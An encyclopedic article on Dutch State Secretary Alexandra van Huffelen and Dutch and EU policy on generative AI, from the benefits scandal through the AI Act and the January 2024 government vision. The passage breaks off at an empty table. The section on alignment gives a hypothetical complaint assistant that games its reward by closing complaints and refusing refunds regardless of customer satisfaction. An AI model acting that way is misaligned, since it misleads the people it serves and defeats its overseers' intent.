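# Alexandra van Huffelen and Dutch and EU policy on the risks of generative AI

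## Her office and Dutch AI policy before ChatGPT reached parliament, 2022 to January 2023

Alexandra van Huffelen (born 1968) is a Dutch politician of Democrats 66 (D66), a social-liberal party. She was State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation in Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet from 10 January 2022 to 2 July 2024. A state secretary is a junior member of the government who works under a minister but has their own portfolio and answers to parliament for it. Van Huffelen's portfolio included much of the government's policy on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). During her term, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass public, and the European Union negotiated the AI Act, its law on AI. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code.

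Van Huffelen studied public administration and worked for the energy company Essent. She became alderwoman for sustainability in Rotterdam in 2010 and ran Amsterdam's public transport operator from 2014. She sat in the Senate for seven months before joining the government in January 2020, and she chaired her party after leaving it.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Van Huffelen's first government post was State Secretary for Finance, where she ran the compensation scheme for victims of the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*). The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded their childcare allowance back. One of them, Chermaine Leysner, received a letter in 2012 reclaiming payments going back to 2008, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The authority used a self-learning algorithm to draw up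 risk profiles of families, and officials penalised people on suspicions based on its indicators.

Racial profiling was part of the system's design, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). People without Dutch nationality faced extra fraud checks, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch Data Protection Authority, judged this to be discrimination, as Amnesty International noted in a later letter. A University of Antwerp summary of the case lists legal, political and socio-economic causes alongside machine learning. The affair brought down the previous Rutte cabinet. Van Huffelen's ministry paid victims €30,000 each to ease the backlog of claims, but the number of applicants kept rising.

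### What she controlled, and how parliament could press her

Van Huffelen's digital portfolio mainly involved coordination, as she explained in a letter of 4 November 2022, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). (The Tweede Kamer is the House of Representatives, which prints letters under the sender's office, so several of hers have the same title.) Her task was to keep all ministries' digital plans in line with a common set of public values and to connect themes that cut across ministries, such as algorithms. Each minister remained responsible for digitalisation in their own field. The Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate, Micky Adriaansens, was responsible for the digital economy, which covered innovation, digital markets, infrastructure and the digitalisation of small firms. Van Huffelen therefore had more say over how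 the state used AI than over the companies that built it. Although she was a state secretary, the government's English website attributed her *Letter to the Parliament on Value-Driven Digitalisation Work Agenda* (2022) to "Minister Van Huffelen for Digitalisation".

Parliament follows such policy through letters, debates and motions. In a parliamentary letter, or *Kamerbrief*, a member of the government formally reports on policy or answers the House's requests. In a committee debate, a few specialist members speak for some minutes each, the government replies and takes interruptions, and after a second round the chair reads out the promises made. Members who want more can ask for a "two-minute debate", a short follow-up in which they table motions. A motion is a request that has political weight but does not legally bind the government. The minister concerned gives an opinion on it before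 the House votes. In a 2022 reply to one motion, Van Huffelen promised to examine how the government could halt an algorithm when nobody can establish that it does not discriminate. She then left the verdict to the House, which by custom means that the government has no objection.

Some of these records are better evidence than others of what Van Huffelen herself thought. In debates and interviews she spoke in her own words, even if officials had prepared some of them. A letter signed by several ministers shows government policy, but an outsider cannot tell who wanted which sentence. Letters she signed alone are better evidence of her views than joint letters but weaker than her spoken remarks, because she often wrote for the whole cabinet, as she did on 4 November.

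The lessons Van Huffelen drew from the benefits scandal concerned how the state handles data and people. Her later caution about AI can be traced to her two years at Finance only as far as her own statements support the link. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën en de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Van Huffelen and Ollongren, 2021) was the letter forwarding to the House the reply that she and Ollongren, then Interior Minister, had sent to Amnesty. Speaking for herself, she told Politico in March 2022 that government decisions based on AI should be "always treated afterwards by a human person". In her November letter she blamed problems with IT systems, and the role of data in the benefits affair, for damaging trust in government. In January 2023, while defending more data sharing between public bodies, she said that after what had happened with the benefits, nobody needed to be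 told what could go wrong (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023, the verbatim record of the debate).

### The Work Agenda and the European law

The Value-Driven Digitalisation Work Agenda, which she sent on 4 November, was the plan for most of her term. Its premise was that policy should start from public values such as privacy, safety, democracy, self-determination and transparency, and only then turn to the technology. Three of its aims were that everyone can take part in the digital age, trust the digital world and control their digital life. Two more covered a digital government that works openly and by public values, and the digital society of the Caribbean part of the Kingdom.

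To take part, people needed digital skills and accessible services. The letter put the number of people without sufficient digital skills or tools at about 2.5 million, but in the January debate she spoke of 4 or 5 million who could not keep up. The difference suggests that the government could measure the problem only roughly. Trust required privacy, protection from discrimination, and action against disinformation and online crime. Control over one's digital life included the right to see and correct one's own data and to understand how an organisation had used an algorithm to reach a decision. To support that control, she promised a supervisor for algorithms and a public register of those the government used. She also announced that self-regulation in the digital field would no longer be non-committal. The most concrete plan, according to the IT magazine Computable, which interviewed her,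 was an experimental electronic wallet for documents such as driving licences.

Less than four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Van Huffelen named quantum technology and synthetic data as examples of new technologies whose effects the government should explore early, but generative AI was not yet a theme.

The cabinet looked to the EU for binding rules on companies. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, which regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It prohibits a few outright, including certain forms of social scoring. High-risk uses, like software that selects job applicants or helps decide who gets a benefit, are legal if the provider meets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The provider must demonstrate this beforehand in a conformity assessment, which an outside body sometimes performs. The main duty for chatbots and artificially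 generated images is transparency, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses, such as spam filters, remain largely unrestricted. A model that can serve almost any purpose is hard to classify by use, and negotiators later wrote separate rules for general-purpose models.

### A supervisor without new powers

The Dutch government wanted to organise supervision without waiting for the Act. The coalition agreement of December 2021 had promised an *algoritmetoezichthouder* (algorithm supervisor) to guard against discrimination, arbitrariness and a lack of transparency. Van Huffelen set out its form in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris* (December 2022), citing the benefits scandal and discriminatory recruitment software as reasons for it. The AP housed the new body and named it the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (algorithm coordination directorate), which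 began work in January 2023.

The directorate was more a coordinator than a supervisor. The ministry had consulted supervisors, academics, companies and civil society groups in the autumn, and many of the experts argued that no single authority could oversee all algorithms, because judging a risk in a hospital or on a stock exchange takes knowledge of that sector. They also had little enthusiasm for a new complaints desk or a shared database. So the directorate received three tasks: to collect and analyse signs of risks that crossed sectors, to improve cooperation among existing supervisors, and to work with them towards a common explanation of the rules. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens announced plans for 2023 that included giving priority to investigating complaints and data-breach reports involving algorithms, which it could do under its older powers.

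The directorate could not overrule other supervisors. Van Huffelen explained this in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris* (May 2023), which she also sent on behalf of the ministers of Economic Affairs and for Legal Protection. Each supervisor kept full authority over its own powers. If an algorithm in health care processed personal data, both the AP and the health inspectorate might have the power to act, and they would have to agree on how to do so. The AP could impose fines under data protection law. Where an algorithm did harm without using personal data, the directorate could warn of the problem and bring the right authorities together, but other bodies had to enforce the rules.

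The budget was also modest, at €1 million in 2023, €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. Separately, the AP received €2.61 million a year from 2023 to strengthen its data protection work on algorithms. *Motie van het lid Leijten* (Leijten, 2023), a motion by the Socialist member Renske Leijten, stated that the AP was not an algorithm supervisor and would have to function as an "expertise centre". Van Huffelen had already answered this kind of criticism in a February debate. Computable reported that she denied the AP was a watchdog without teeth and pointed to the €2.75 million fine it had imposed on the tax authority for its discriminatory handling of benefit applicants' nationality. The fine shows that the AP could penalise violations, but it had acted as a data protection authority, with powers that predated the directorate.

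The register, which she had also promised, opened in December 2022 and had 96 searchable algorithms by mid-month. Registration was voluntary. In October 2024 the national audit office found that just 5% of the government's AI systems were in the register, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

### The debate of 25 January 2023

Van Huffelen and Adriaansens appeared before the House's committee on digital affairs on 25 January 2023. The formal subject was *Opgave AI* ("Mission AI"), a 2021 report by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), a government advisory body. *Opgave AI* called AI a "system technology", one that spreads through the whole economy and society, and made ten recommendations for embedding it well. The cabinet had taken about a year to reply.

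Four members attended. The harshest critic was Van Weerdenburg of the right-wing PVV, who called the reply "window dressing". It ran to eighteen pages and was signed by six members of the government, but she had expected an implementation plan with dates. She also wanted the independent coordination centre for AI that the WRR had proposed. Adriaansens refused, saying that a committee of senior officials, the Dutch AI Coalition of some 500 organisations and the new directorate at the AP already handled coordination. Van Weerdenburg had a point about accountability, since the House could follow consultation inside ministries only through the ministers' own reports. Adriaansens answered that an outside centre would shift responsibility away from the cabinet.

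Bouchallikh of GroenLinks, the green party, asked Van Huffelen whether the human rights test for algorithms would be compulsory. Van Huffelen said it would, citing Articles 9 and 10 of the Council's draft of the AI Act. Those articles are about risk management and data quality, so she somewhat overstated what they required. She added later that the test would also apply to law enforcement and border control. She told Dekker-Abdulaziz, a fellow member of D66, that registration of government algorithms could become compulsory in 2024 at the earliest. She shared Dekker-Abdulaziz's worry that AI could carry existing inequality into the digital world, and called it one of the main reasons for regulating. She also offered the House a briefing on the AI treaty then under negotiation in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU.

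ChatGPT came up repeatedly, although it was not on the agenda. Rajkowski of the VVD, Rutte's liberal party, had that day published a newspaper article written entirely by the chatbot. She asked, also on behalf of the Party for the Animals, about "value alignment", meaning ways to keep advanced AI acting on human values. Adriaansens promised to take the idea into the European negotiations. When Dekker-Abdulaziz raised the copyrighted texts that ChatGPT draws on, Adriaansens replied that the existing rules applied to it too and that the difficulty was in applying them.

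When Bouchallikh asked whether the AP had enough capacity, Van Huffelen read out ChatGPT's answer, which consisted of generalities about the importance of proper resources. She called the answer "fantastic" but also empty, and concluded that the tool had limits and that political choices belonged to politicians. Bouchallikh pointed out that she was still waiting for a reply. Van Huffelen then said that the AP had enough money for the new task and that its budget would rise to €3.6 million the following year. Her letter of a month earlier had given €2 million for 2024 and €3.6 million only for 2026. She promised to review the AP's role every year.

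A little later, she said that ChatGPT was not the algorithm that worried her most. She understood why teachers were concerned about essays, and admitted that as a child she would probably have used it for hers. She was more troubled by AI whose workings were much less clear, such as the social media algorithms that show people different information and can lead someone from a question into a bubble that stirs up hatred and polarisation. She thought people now knew "a bit" how ChatGPT worked, which was optimistic, because even the developers of large language models could not explain in detail why a model gave a particular answer. Her ranking still matched the policy she had been building, which dealt with algorithms that sort people and steer what they see. She did not expect the ranking to stay settled for long, and told the committee that within a month there would no doubt be other forms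 of AI, some bringing fine things and some perhaps very nasty ones.

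## The response to ChatGPT and the AI Act negotiations, 2023

In January 2023 the House sent the government written questions about newspaper reports of pupils using ChatGPT. Van Huffelen and Adriaansens (2023) replied on 13 March, also on behalf of three other ministers. Ten days later, the discussion in a committee debate on digital public services was about the government's own staff.

Van Weerdenburg, who had been very critical in January, thought generative AI might ease the shortage of IT workers in government. She cited GitHub's figure that programmers wrote code 55% faster with Copilot, its coding assistant, and research for OpenAI suggesting that generative AI would affect at least a tenth of the work of about 80% of American workers. Both figures came from companies that sold such tools. She asked whether government programmers could use Copilot, and whether Van Huffelen would order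 a quick scan of what AI would mean for government staff.

Van Huffelen found the technology "very tempting", according to the Tweede Kamer's record, but first wanted to be sure that it did what it should. She expected the AI Act to help by requiring algorithms to have a quality mark before use, and she hoped that makers of generative AI would apply for one as soon as the law existed. She overstated the draft's requirements, since it required prior assessment only for high-risk uses, which did not include writing code. When Van Weerdenburg pressed her for a yes or no, she said that Copilot was "not forbidden", provided programmers understood what they were doing. She also thought generative AI could help explain complicated government letters to citizens, an idea from a hackathon.

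Van Huffelen agreed to the quick scan, but the chair left it out when reading back the promises, and Van Weerdenburg had to ask for it to be added. The scan had no deadline. The day before, Van Huffelen had also promised Van Weerdenburg a study of AI's impact on society.

### The motion for a vision

The House returned to AI on 28 March, in a two-minute debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023). Rajkowski mentioned a report in that morning's Telegraaf about a young Belgian who had killed himself, allegedly after a chatbot persuaded him to. Van Weerdenburg warned against talking as if chatbots could already think for themselves, since alarming answers often depended on what the user had typed. Rajkowski replied that a chatbot's output should respect Dutch norms whatever the prompt.

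Dekker-Abdulaziz argued that the government's 2019 AI action plan was badly out of date. She asked for an integrated vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products such as generative AI. Rajkowski wanted the cabinet to list the harm AI could do to Dutch society and to ask organisations how they would limit it before the AI Act applied. Adriaansens, who answered for the government, left the House to decide on both motions. She again advised against a coordination centre for AI, which Van Weerdenburg had also proposed in a motion.

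In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, dated 28 March, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) also took up "AI alignment", which Rajkowski had raised in January. The two members then co-signed each other's motions. The amended version of the request for a vision is dated 4 April, and a large majority of the House adopted it that month.

### The call for a pause

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter signed by prominent figures in technology. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. One of its questions was whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. In *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2023), Leijten asked on 30 March whether the State Secretary supported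 a pause. Van Huffelen did not reply until 27 June. She wrote in the first person but also on behalf of Adriaansens.

She recognised the signatories' concerns and thought it good that they had raised them. But she objected that they looked mostly to the future, while generative AI was already having effects, for example through disinformation and in education. She argued that a pause would not solve those problems, so the government had to act now. She called the potential for disinformation and manipulation worrying and in some cases potentially disruptive.

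Her argument holds for the problems she named, because a halt to training stronger models would have left ChatGPT online. It does not address the signatories' main worry, which was about systems that did not yet exist. A government could also have tackled disinformation while supporting a pause. In her answers to Leijten, she did not mention loss of control or human extinction. She acknowledged that the speed of development brought uncertainty, and cited the WRR's view that nobody can predict the effects of new AI on public values. She concluded from this that society needed a continuous debate and that the government needed a "learning approach".

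*Generatieve AI* (2023), a survey of the technology by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute, describes a disagreement among experts about which danger was greater. Some thought computers could become powerful enough to threaten human survival. Others found that exaggerated or pointed to short-term risks such as prejudice and incorrect output. Van Huffelen also emphasized short-term risks in her reply to the pause letter.

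Leijten also asked whether technology companies should decide the social questions that AI raises. Van Huffelen agreed that these questions deserved a broad public dialogue. She described responsibility as shared between providers, users, scientists, schools, citizens and governments, and cited the Dutch AI Coalition, which includes companies, as an example of the cabinet's efforts. She pointed to European law for firm limits, saying it allowed companies to sell digital products only if these were safe and respected human rights. She used stronger language in a lecture to about sixty students, which Mare reported in *Kunnen we het digitale beest nog temmen*, an undated article from her time as State Secretary. She said people had looked only at the opportunities of digitalisation for far too long, which had turned the digital world into a kind of Wild West.

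Leijten also asked for a single framework of values for the government's use of digital technology, which the House had already requested in a motion. Van Huffelen replied that several frameworks already applied. One code for digital public administration had three foundations, six principles and thirty values. She thought officials needed help applying the existing frameworks, so she was drawing up an overview of the compulsory and recommended steps for anyone developing or using an algorithm. She promised to write to the House about it before the summer, and her letter on regulating algorithms followed in July. That month the cabinet fell over asylum policy, and she stayed on as a caretaker.

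### A team that could step in

Van Huffelen wanted a faster response than legislation, which takes years, and on 6 September she wrote in the newspaper NRC that she would work on a "rapid response team". Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) cited the article in a motion in October. They understood the team to be a group of experts from inside and outside government who would follow the newest technologies, react quickly and preferably look ahead. They wanted it to be independent and in place by the end of March 2024.

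On 18 October, the two members tabled another motion, asking the government to examine whether the Netherlands needed an advisory body on AI, similar to its Cyber Security Council, for developments that could not wait for legislation (Tweede Kamer, *Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023*, 2023). Van Huffelen supported the idea and left the House to decide on the motion. After a cabinet session at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence, ministries had already begun designing the rapid response team with scientists and civil society organisations. She said the team would be able to intervene quickly as well as advise.

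She did not explain what the team could intervene in, or under which law. An advisory group needs only experts and access to ministers, but stopping a company from offering a product requires a legal power. Even the AP's new directorate had not received such a power.

### Which models the AI Act should cover

In the same debate, Van Huffelen set out the Dutch position on the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, also known as foundation models. ChatGPT had made these rules the most urgent part of the act, and negotiators from the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission were still working them out.

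Van Weerdenburg's motion asked the government to argue for a narrow definition of general-purpose AI and to concentrate on the risks of applications rather than on the technology and the models. One argument for this is that the same model can write a birthday poem or help reject a job applicant, and a law based on use spares developers from duties over the poem. But a firm that builds recruitment software on someone else's model has to answer for the result, even though it cannot see what the developer trained the model on or how well the developer tested it. The motion also asked for good information along the chain from developers to such firms.

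Van Huffelen advised against the motion. The cabinet wanted a broad definition. It also wanted transparency about how foundation models were built, so that developers building new systems on them could judge whether they were doing so responsibly. It would consider the opportunities and risks of both the models and the systems built on them. She said this was the Dutch position for the rest of the negotiations.

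A month later France, Germany and Italy took a position much closer to Van Weerdenburg's. They argued in a joint paper that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. They proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, under which developers would publish "model cards" describing a model's abilities and limits, with no sanctions at first. France and Germany had young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that stood to benefit from lighter rules. Model cards would have provided some of the transparency Van Huffelen wanted. The main difference was that she wanted transparency covered in the Act itself, where an authority could enforce it.

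The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 8 December. Transparency requirements would apply to all general-purpose models, according to the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024), once the member states and the European Parliament had approved the text. Under the Act, every provider of such a model has to:

- keep technical documentation on the model;
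- give the companies that build on it the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material used for training.

Providers that release their models as open source are exempt from some of this.

The Act sets stricter duties for the most powerful models, which it classes as models with systemic risk. A model falls into this category by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, which includes deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must reduce the risks this reveals, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A new AI Office within the European Commission is responsible for enforcement.

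The outcome was closer to the position Van Huffelen had defended in October than to the joint paper, although it kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply. It also included compulsory evaluations and incident reports, which she had not mentioned when she asked for transparency in the October debate. The Netherlands was one of 27 member states, so the resemblance does not prove that it had much influence.

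### What the quick scan found

Three days after the agreement in Brussels, Van Huffelen sent the House the quick scan and her first rules for central government's use of generative AI. The office of the government's chief information officer had carried out the scan, published as CIO Rijk's *Rapport snelle doorlichting impact generatieve AI op (IT-) overheidspersoneel* (2023). The office sent a questionnaire to the heads of the government's IT organisations in late April. Eight organisations replied in late May, including the ministries of Justice and Defence, the tax authority and Rijkswaterstaat, the agency for roads and waterways.

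Most of their official experiments took place in closed test environments. Many civil servants, however, were already using public tools such as ChatGPT at work to write code, summarise texts or rewrite them in simpler Dutch. The organisations thought generative AI could also help draft memos from a few bullet points, take minutes and handle freedom of information requests.

The organisations gave mixed answers about the staff shortage. In the longer term, they expected IT workers to become more productive and some jobs to disappear as software took over tasks such as testing and data labelling. In the short term, they expected more work because people would have to maintain and improve the new systems. Van Huffelen concluded that she could not yet tell whether generative AI would relieve the shortage, but she considered Van Weerdenburg's question answered.

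The risks ranged from leaks of personal data through careless prompts to a loss of critical thinking. They also included citizens not knowing whether an official or a machine had written to them, and the government falling behind and becoming a less attractive employer. The report is inconsistent on copyright, listing the rapid production of "copyright-free" content as an opportunity and copyright infringement as a risk.

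CIO Rijk described the scan as unscientific, possibly incomplete and perhaps already out of date. Participation was voluntary, and the answers were half a year old when the House received them. They are too limited to support any estimate of productivity, but are better evidence that staff had not waited for permission to use generative AI and that their organisations wanted guidelines soon.

### The provisional position of December 2023

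Officials had started from the European Commission's internal guidelines of May 2023, which dealt with generative AI available online. The ministries' data protection officers then asked how far such tools complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Interior Ministry also sought outside advice. Open Nieuwsbank's *Kamerbrief over Voorlopig standpunt voor Rijksorganisaties bij het gebruik van generatieve AI* lists annexes that include advice from Pels Rijcken, the law firm that acts as state attorney, and a letter from the AP, the Dutch data protection authority.

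Van Huffelen combined the advisers' objections in one list in her letter of 11 December, which the Tweede Kamer printed. Several concerned personal data. Developers had scraped much of their training data from websites, and it could include private information. A model could contain false or biased information about people, who had very little opportunity to see, correct or delete it. A provider could reuse what people typed to improve the model, so sensitive details might later become public. A model could also infer such details from a conversation. The other objections were about copyright. Many providers did not disclose which protected works they had used, and the courts had not yet ruled on whether scraping for training data was lawful.

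The rules depended heavily on whether the government had a contract with the provider. Without one, an organisation could only accept the provider's general terms or not use the tool. It could not make agreements about the data its staff typed in or obtain guarantees about the origin of the training data. Van Huffelen wrote that tools without a contract, such as ChatGPT, Google's Bard and the image generator Midjourney, generally did not demonstrably comply with privacy and copyright law. Central government organisations were therefore not to use them where doing so risked breaking the law, unless both provider and user could show compliance.

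Before using any other tool, an organisation had to carry out at least a preliminary data protection impact assessment for each use, which examines the risks to people whose data the tool processes. It also had to carry out an algorithm impact assessment, such as the government's existing one on human rights. Its chief information officer and data protection officer then advised on the results. Tools under contract also had to meet the government's standard purchasing terms, and staff had to receive training or guidelines. Open-source tools went through the same assessments, but the government preferred them because they were more transparent.

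Suppose an official at a benefits agency wants to summarise letters from citizens with the free version of ChatGPT. The letters contain names and addresses, and probably details about debts or illness. Pasting them into the chatbot would send this information to a company that has no agreement with the agency and might use it for training. The official cannot show that this is lawful, so it is not allowed.

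If the agency buys a business version, the contract can forbid the provider to reuse the letters. The data protection assessment would then have to establish, among other things, whether the agency may process the letters this way and how long the provider keeps them. The algorithm assessment would cover errors and who checks for them, for instance when a summary leaves out the one sentence in which someone objects to a decision. The agency can begin once the two officers have given their advice and the official has learned to use the tool. If it later wants the tool to draft replies as well, that new use needs its own analysis.

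The rules also covered pilot projects and outside firms that used generative AI in work for central government. They did not bind municipalities, which Van Huffelen still wanted to talk to. They allowed exceptions for fields such as national security and criminal investigation.

Van Huffelen wrote in the letter that her position was "not a categorical ban" but a restatement of existing law, which set a framework for using the technology and left room for experiments. To an official who had been using ChatGPT every day, it could still easily look like a ban. She had included the words "in principle" because some providers without a contract might be able to comply.

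Van Huffelen was right that generative AI as a whole was not banned, since contracted and open-source tools remained possible. For free public chatbots, however, the policy was close to a ban, because an official could not prove what a company had trained its model on, and she had herself written that such tools generally fell short. In March she had told the House that programmers could use Copilot as long as they understood what they were doing, but now the organisation had to demonstrate beforehand that a use was lawful.

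A contract could protect the letters in the example, but it did not remove the copyright objection. The business version of a chatbot often runs on the same model as the free one, trained on the same scraped texts. As long as no court had ruled on scraping, neither the provider nor the ministry could be certain that the model complied with copyright law.

The ministry's English-language summary, *Preliminary position of the cabinet on Generative AI* (Digital Government, 2023), appeared the next day. It covered the legal requirements and the assessments but left out the restriction on tools without a contract, the part that mattered most to staff already using ChatGPT.

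Van Huffelen planned to take stock of what government organisations were doing with generative AI, run pilots in controlled environments, produce a practical guide and tighten purchasing terms. Her ministry would also ask providers whether they could offer the technology responsibly within the government's existing office software. She expected to say more in 2024 about the fields in which officials could use it, and to review the position at the end of that year. New rules replaced that position in 2025.

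## The government-wide vision on generative AI, January 2024

Five weeks after the provisional position, the House received the vision it had requested in April 2023. Van Huffelen, Adriaansens and Robbert Dijkgraaf, the Minister of Education, Culture and Science, signed the cover letter of 17 January 2024, also on behalf of the ministers of the Interior and of Social Affairs and Employment. The vision reflects what a caretaker cabinet could agree on, not necessarily everything Van Huffelen wanted.

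Work had started in May 2023, according to an appendix to the Government of the Netherlands' *The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands*. Officials held sessions on fields such as health care, transport and employment, and posted interim results on an online forum. The Dutch AI Coalition helped them organise meetings with residents. Officials also consulted a sounding board that included the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the trade union federation FNV, the employers' organisation VNO-NCW and the police. The Interior Ministry commissioned the Rathenau Instituut's survey of the technology. The survey also fulfilled Van Huffelen's promise to Van Weerdenburg of a study of AI's impact on society.

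### The launch and the 60% figure

At the launch, Van Huffelen cited the International Monetary Fund's claim that AI could affect up to 60% of jobs in developed economies. She did not want to leave the country's socioeconomic security "exclusively in the hands of major tech companies", according to a Dutch government press release. She added, "By stating our principles now, we will maintain control in the future." Adriaansens spoke mainly about competition, saying that Asia and the US had taken the lead and Europe would have to catch up. Dijkgraaf talked about talent and supercomputers.

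Van Huffelen's figure came from a study the IMF had published three days before the date of the letter. Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Gen-AI* that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and almost 40% worldwide, were "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do much of what the work requires. They then estimated whether AI was more likely to help the people in those jobs or to replace them. A judge's work is highly exposed, for example, but society will probably want a human to give the verdict. A telemarketer is less protected from replacement. In advanced economies, roughly half of the exposed jobs could benefit from AI, while in the other half it might take over key tasks and reduce demand for workers.

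Van Huffelen's wording was accurate, since "affected" covers both groups. But she turned directly to economic security, and a listener could easily have concluded that 60% of jobs were in danger, about twice the share that the study put at risk of replacement. The figure was also an average for advanced economies, and it measured what AI might do rather than how many employers would use it. It was still in use in January 2026, when the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said AI could transform or eliminate 60% of jobs, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos.

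### Tenfold growth a year

The vision cites two growth rates from the research group Epoch AI. The computing power that developers used to train generative models was growing fourfold a year, and their algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year. More efficient algorithms need less computing to reach the same result. After one year at these rates, a developer could therefore train a model as if with ten times as much computing power (4 × 2.5), and after two years as if with a hundred times as much.

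The government called this "stacked exponential growth" and expected models to become much more proficient. Models generally improve with scale, but each further improvement takes a larger increase in computing, so tenfold growth in effective computing does not make a model ten times as good.

The government also expected models to become cheaper, to combine text with images and sound, and to act more independently. New systems could already plan a task, connect digital tools and use them in sequence, for instance to book an airline ticket. The government found no scientific consensus that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed yet, meaning technology that performs at or above human level in many domains. It was certain only that major powers and technology companies were investing large sums, and that Dutch and other European companies lacked the resources to compete. To follow progress,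 the ministries planned to use work by Epoch AI and the forecasting platform Metaculus.

### Risks to people, markets and work

The government described most risks as the downside of an opportunity. For example, a model that explains a difficult text can also invent a source. For individuals, the government was concerned about discrimination, privacy, copyright and the loss of skills such as critical thinking if people left too much to a chatbot. Personalised content could also manipulate users through their unconscious desires.

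The government was concerned about dependence on a few American companies with the data, computing power and staff to build the largest models. These companies could raise prices or keep competitors out by tying AI to services that people already used. The American company NVIDIA designed more than 75% of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. The Netherlands had some influence in this supply chain because it made almost all of the lithography machines used to produce the chips.

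The vision is more cautious about jobs than Van Huffelen's statement might suggest. Most economists did not expect generative AI to reduce the total number of jobs in the long term, but people could lose work faster than they could retrain, and some might remain unemployed for years. Highly skilled workers were more exposed than in earlier waves of automation, but were also the most likely to benefit. The cabinet asked the Social and Economic Council, an advisory body of employers, unions and independent experts, to study the effects. The request is annexed to the government's *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI*.

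The government named six risks to society as a whole:

- A small number of people and "superstar firms" could take most of the gains, which would increase inequality.
- Training and running models uses a great deal of energy, and training GPT-3 alone had caused about 500 tonnes of CO2 emissions.
- Disinformation, deepfakes and invented facts could degrade the information on which democratic debate depends.
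- Advanced AI could affect military security and shift the balance of power between countries.
- Malicious users could automate cyberattacks or get help in making dangerous viruses.
- Models could cause incidents, for example by giving wrong results in crucial processes.

The energy section of the English version wrongly states that a chat of 20 to 50 answers takes about 50 milligrams of cooling water, "equivalent to a bottle of water". The Rathenau Instituut's *Generative AI* (2024), the English edition of its survey, gives about 500 millilitres, ten thousand times as much.

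### Alignment and two kinds of systemic risk

The vision discusses alignment, which members of the House had raised in early 2023, under incidents. It says AI systems might "more or less autonomously pursue goals in ways that cause harm", and cites a New Scientist article on the alignment problem. The part on safety explains that this is difficult to prevent because nobody can predict when a model will behave unreliably, or verify that it has correctly learned the objectives its developers set.

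Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to resolve customers' complaints but trains it by rewarding every complaint closed. The assistant may learn to close complaints whether or not the customer is satisfied. An employee can notice the problem while the assistant only drafts replies, but customers will find out first if it can send replies and refuse refunds on its own. The government described a trend towards models that act or make decisions independently, and recognised that the lack of insight into models would matter more once they did.

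This went further than Van Huffelen's answer to the pause letter, in which she had not mentioned loss of control. Still, the government treated harmful goals as a possible cause of accidents and did not discuss human extinction. It also thought AI might eventually make so many fewer mistakes than humans that people should no longer do certain tasks.

In the vision, the government used "systemic security risks" to mean diffuse harm to society, such as growing inequality, sudden changes in the labour market or shifts in military power. The term is distinct from models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most powerful models. If a thousand firms each replaced a few office workers with a modest chatbot, the combined effect could be a systemic security risk even if none of the chatbots used a model in the Act's category, and no provider would have to be accountable for the result.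 The government admitted that targeted measures could hardly prevent this kind of harm. It promised research, monitoring and cooperation with like-minded countries, so that the effects would not simply "befall us", as it thought the effects of social media had.

### The four principles

The government wanted generative AI to be safe and equitable, to serve human welfare and autonomy, and to contribute to sustainability and prosperity. Safety covered misuse, incidents and systemic security risks.

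Under equity, the government raised but did not settle the question of who is responsible when a model causes harm: its developer, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that introduced it or the user. It also wanted regular tests for discrimination, equal access to the technology and fair pay for the people who label data to improve models.

Welfare and autonomy meant that AI should not replace human contact where people need it, and that workers should keep control over the content of their work. This could conflict with prosperity, which depended partly on higher productivity. The government wrote that far-reaching automation of work processes "must be avoided", but elsewhere it supported models that fully automate tasks "where possible and desirable". It suggested that works councils and collective agreements could help introduce AI in companies, but gave them no new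 powers to decide what was desirable.

On sustainability, the government promised not to use generative AI if it caused great harm to people and the planet. That promise would be hard to check because, as the government acknowledged, there was no standardised way to measure AI's climate impact.

### What had funding

The plans fell under six action lines: collaboration, monitoring developments, laws and regulations, knowledge and skills, innovation, and supervision and enforcement. Each action had a responsible ministry or other body, and nearly all had a timeline. The Government of the Netherlands said it had funding for the new actions, but not yet for possible measures it was still exploring. In a note to the cover letter, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations left decisions on those measures and their funding to the next government. The vision's tables list both groups under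 "new actions", so readers have to look for the word "exploring" to tell them apart.

| Plan | Status in January 2024 | Period | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
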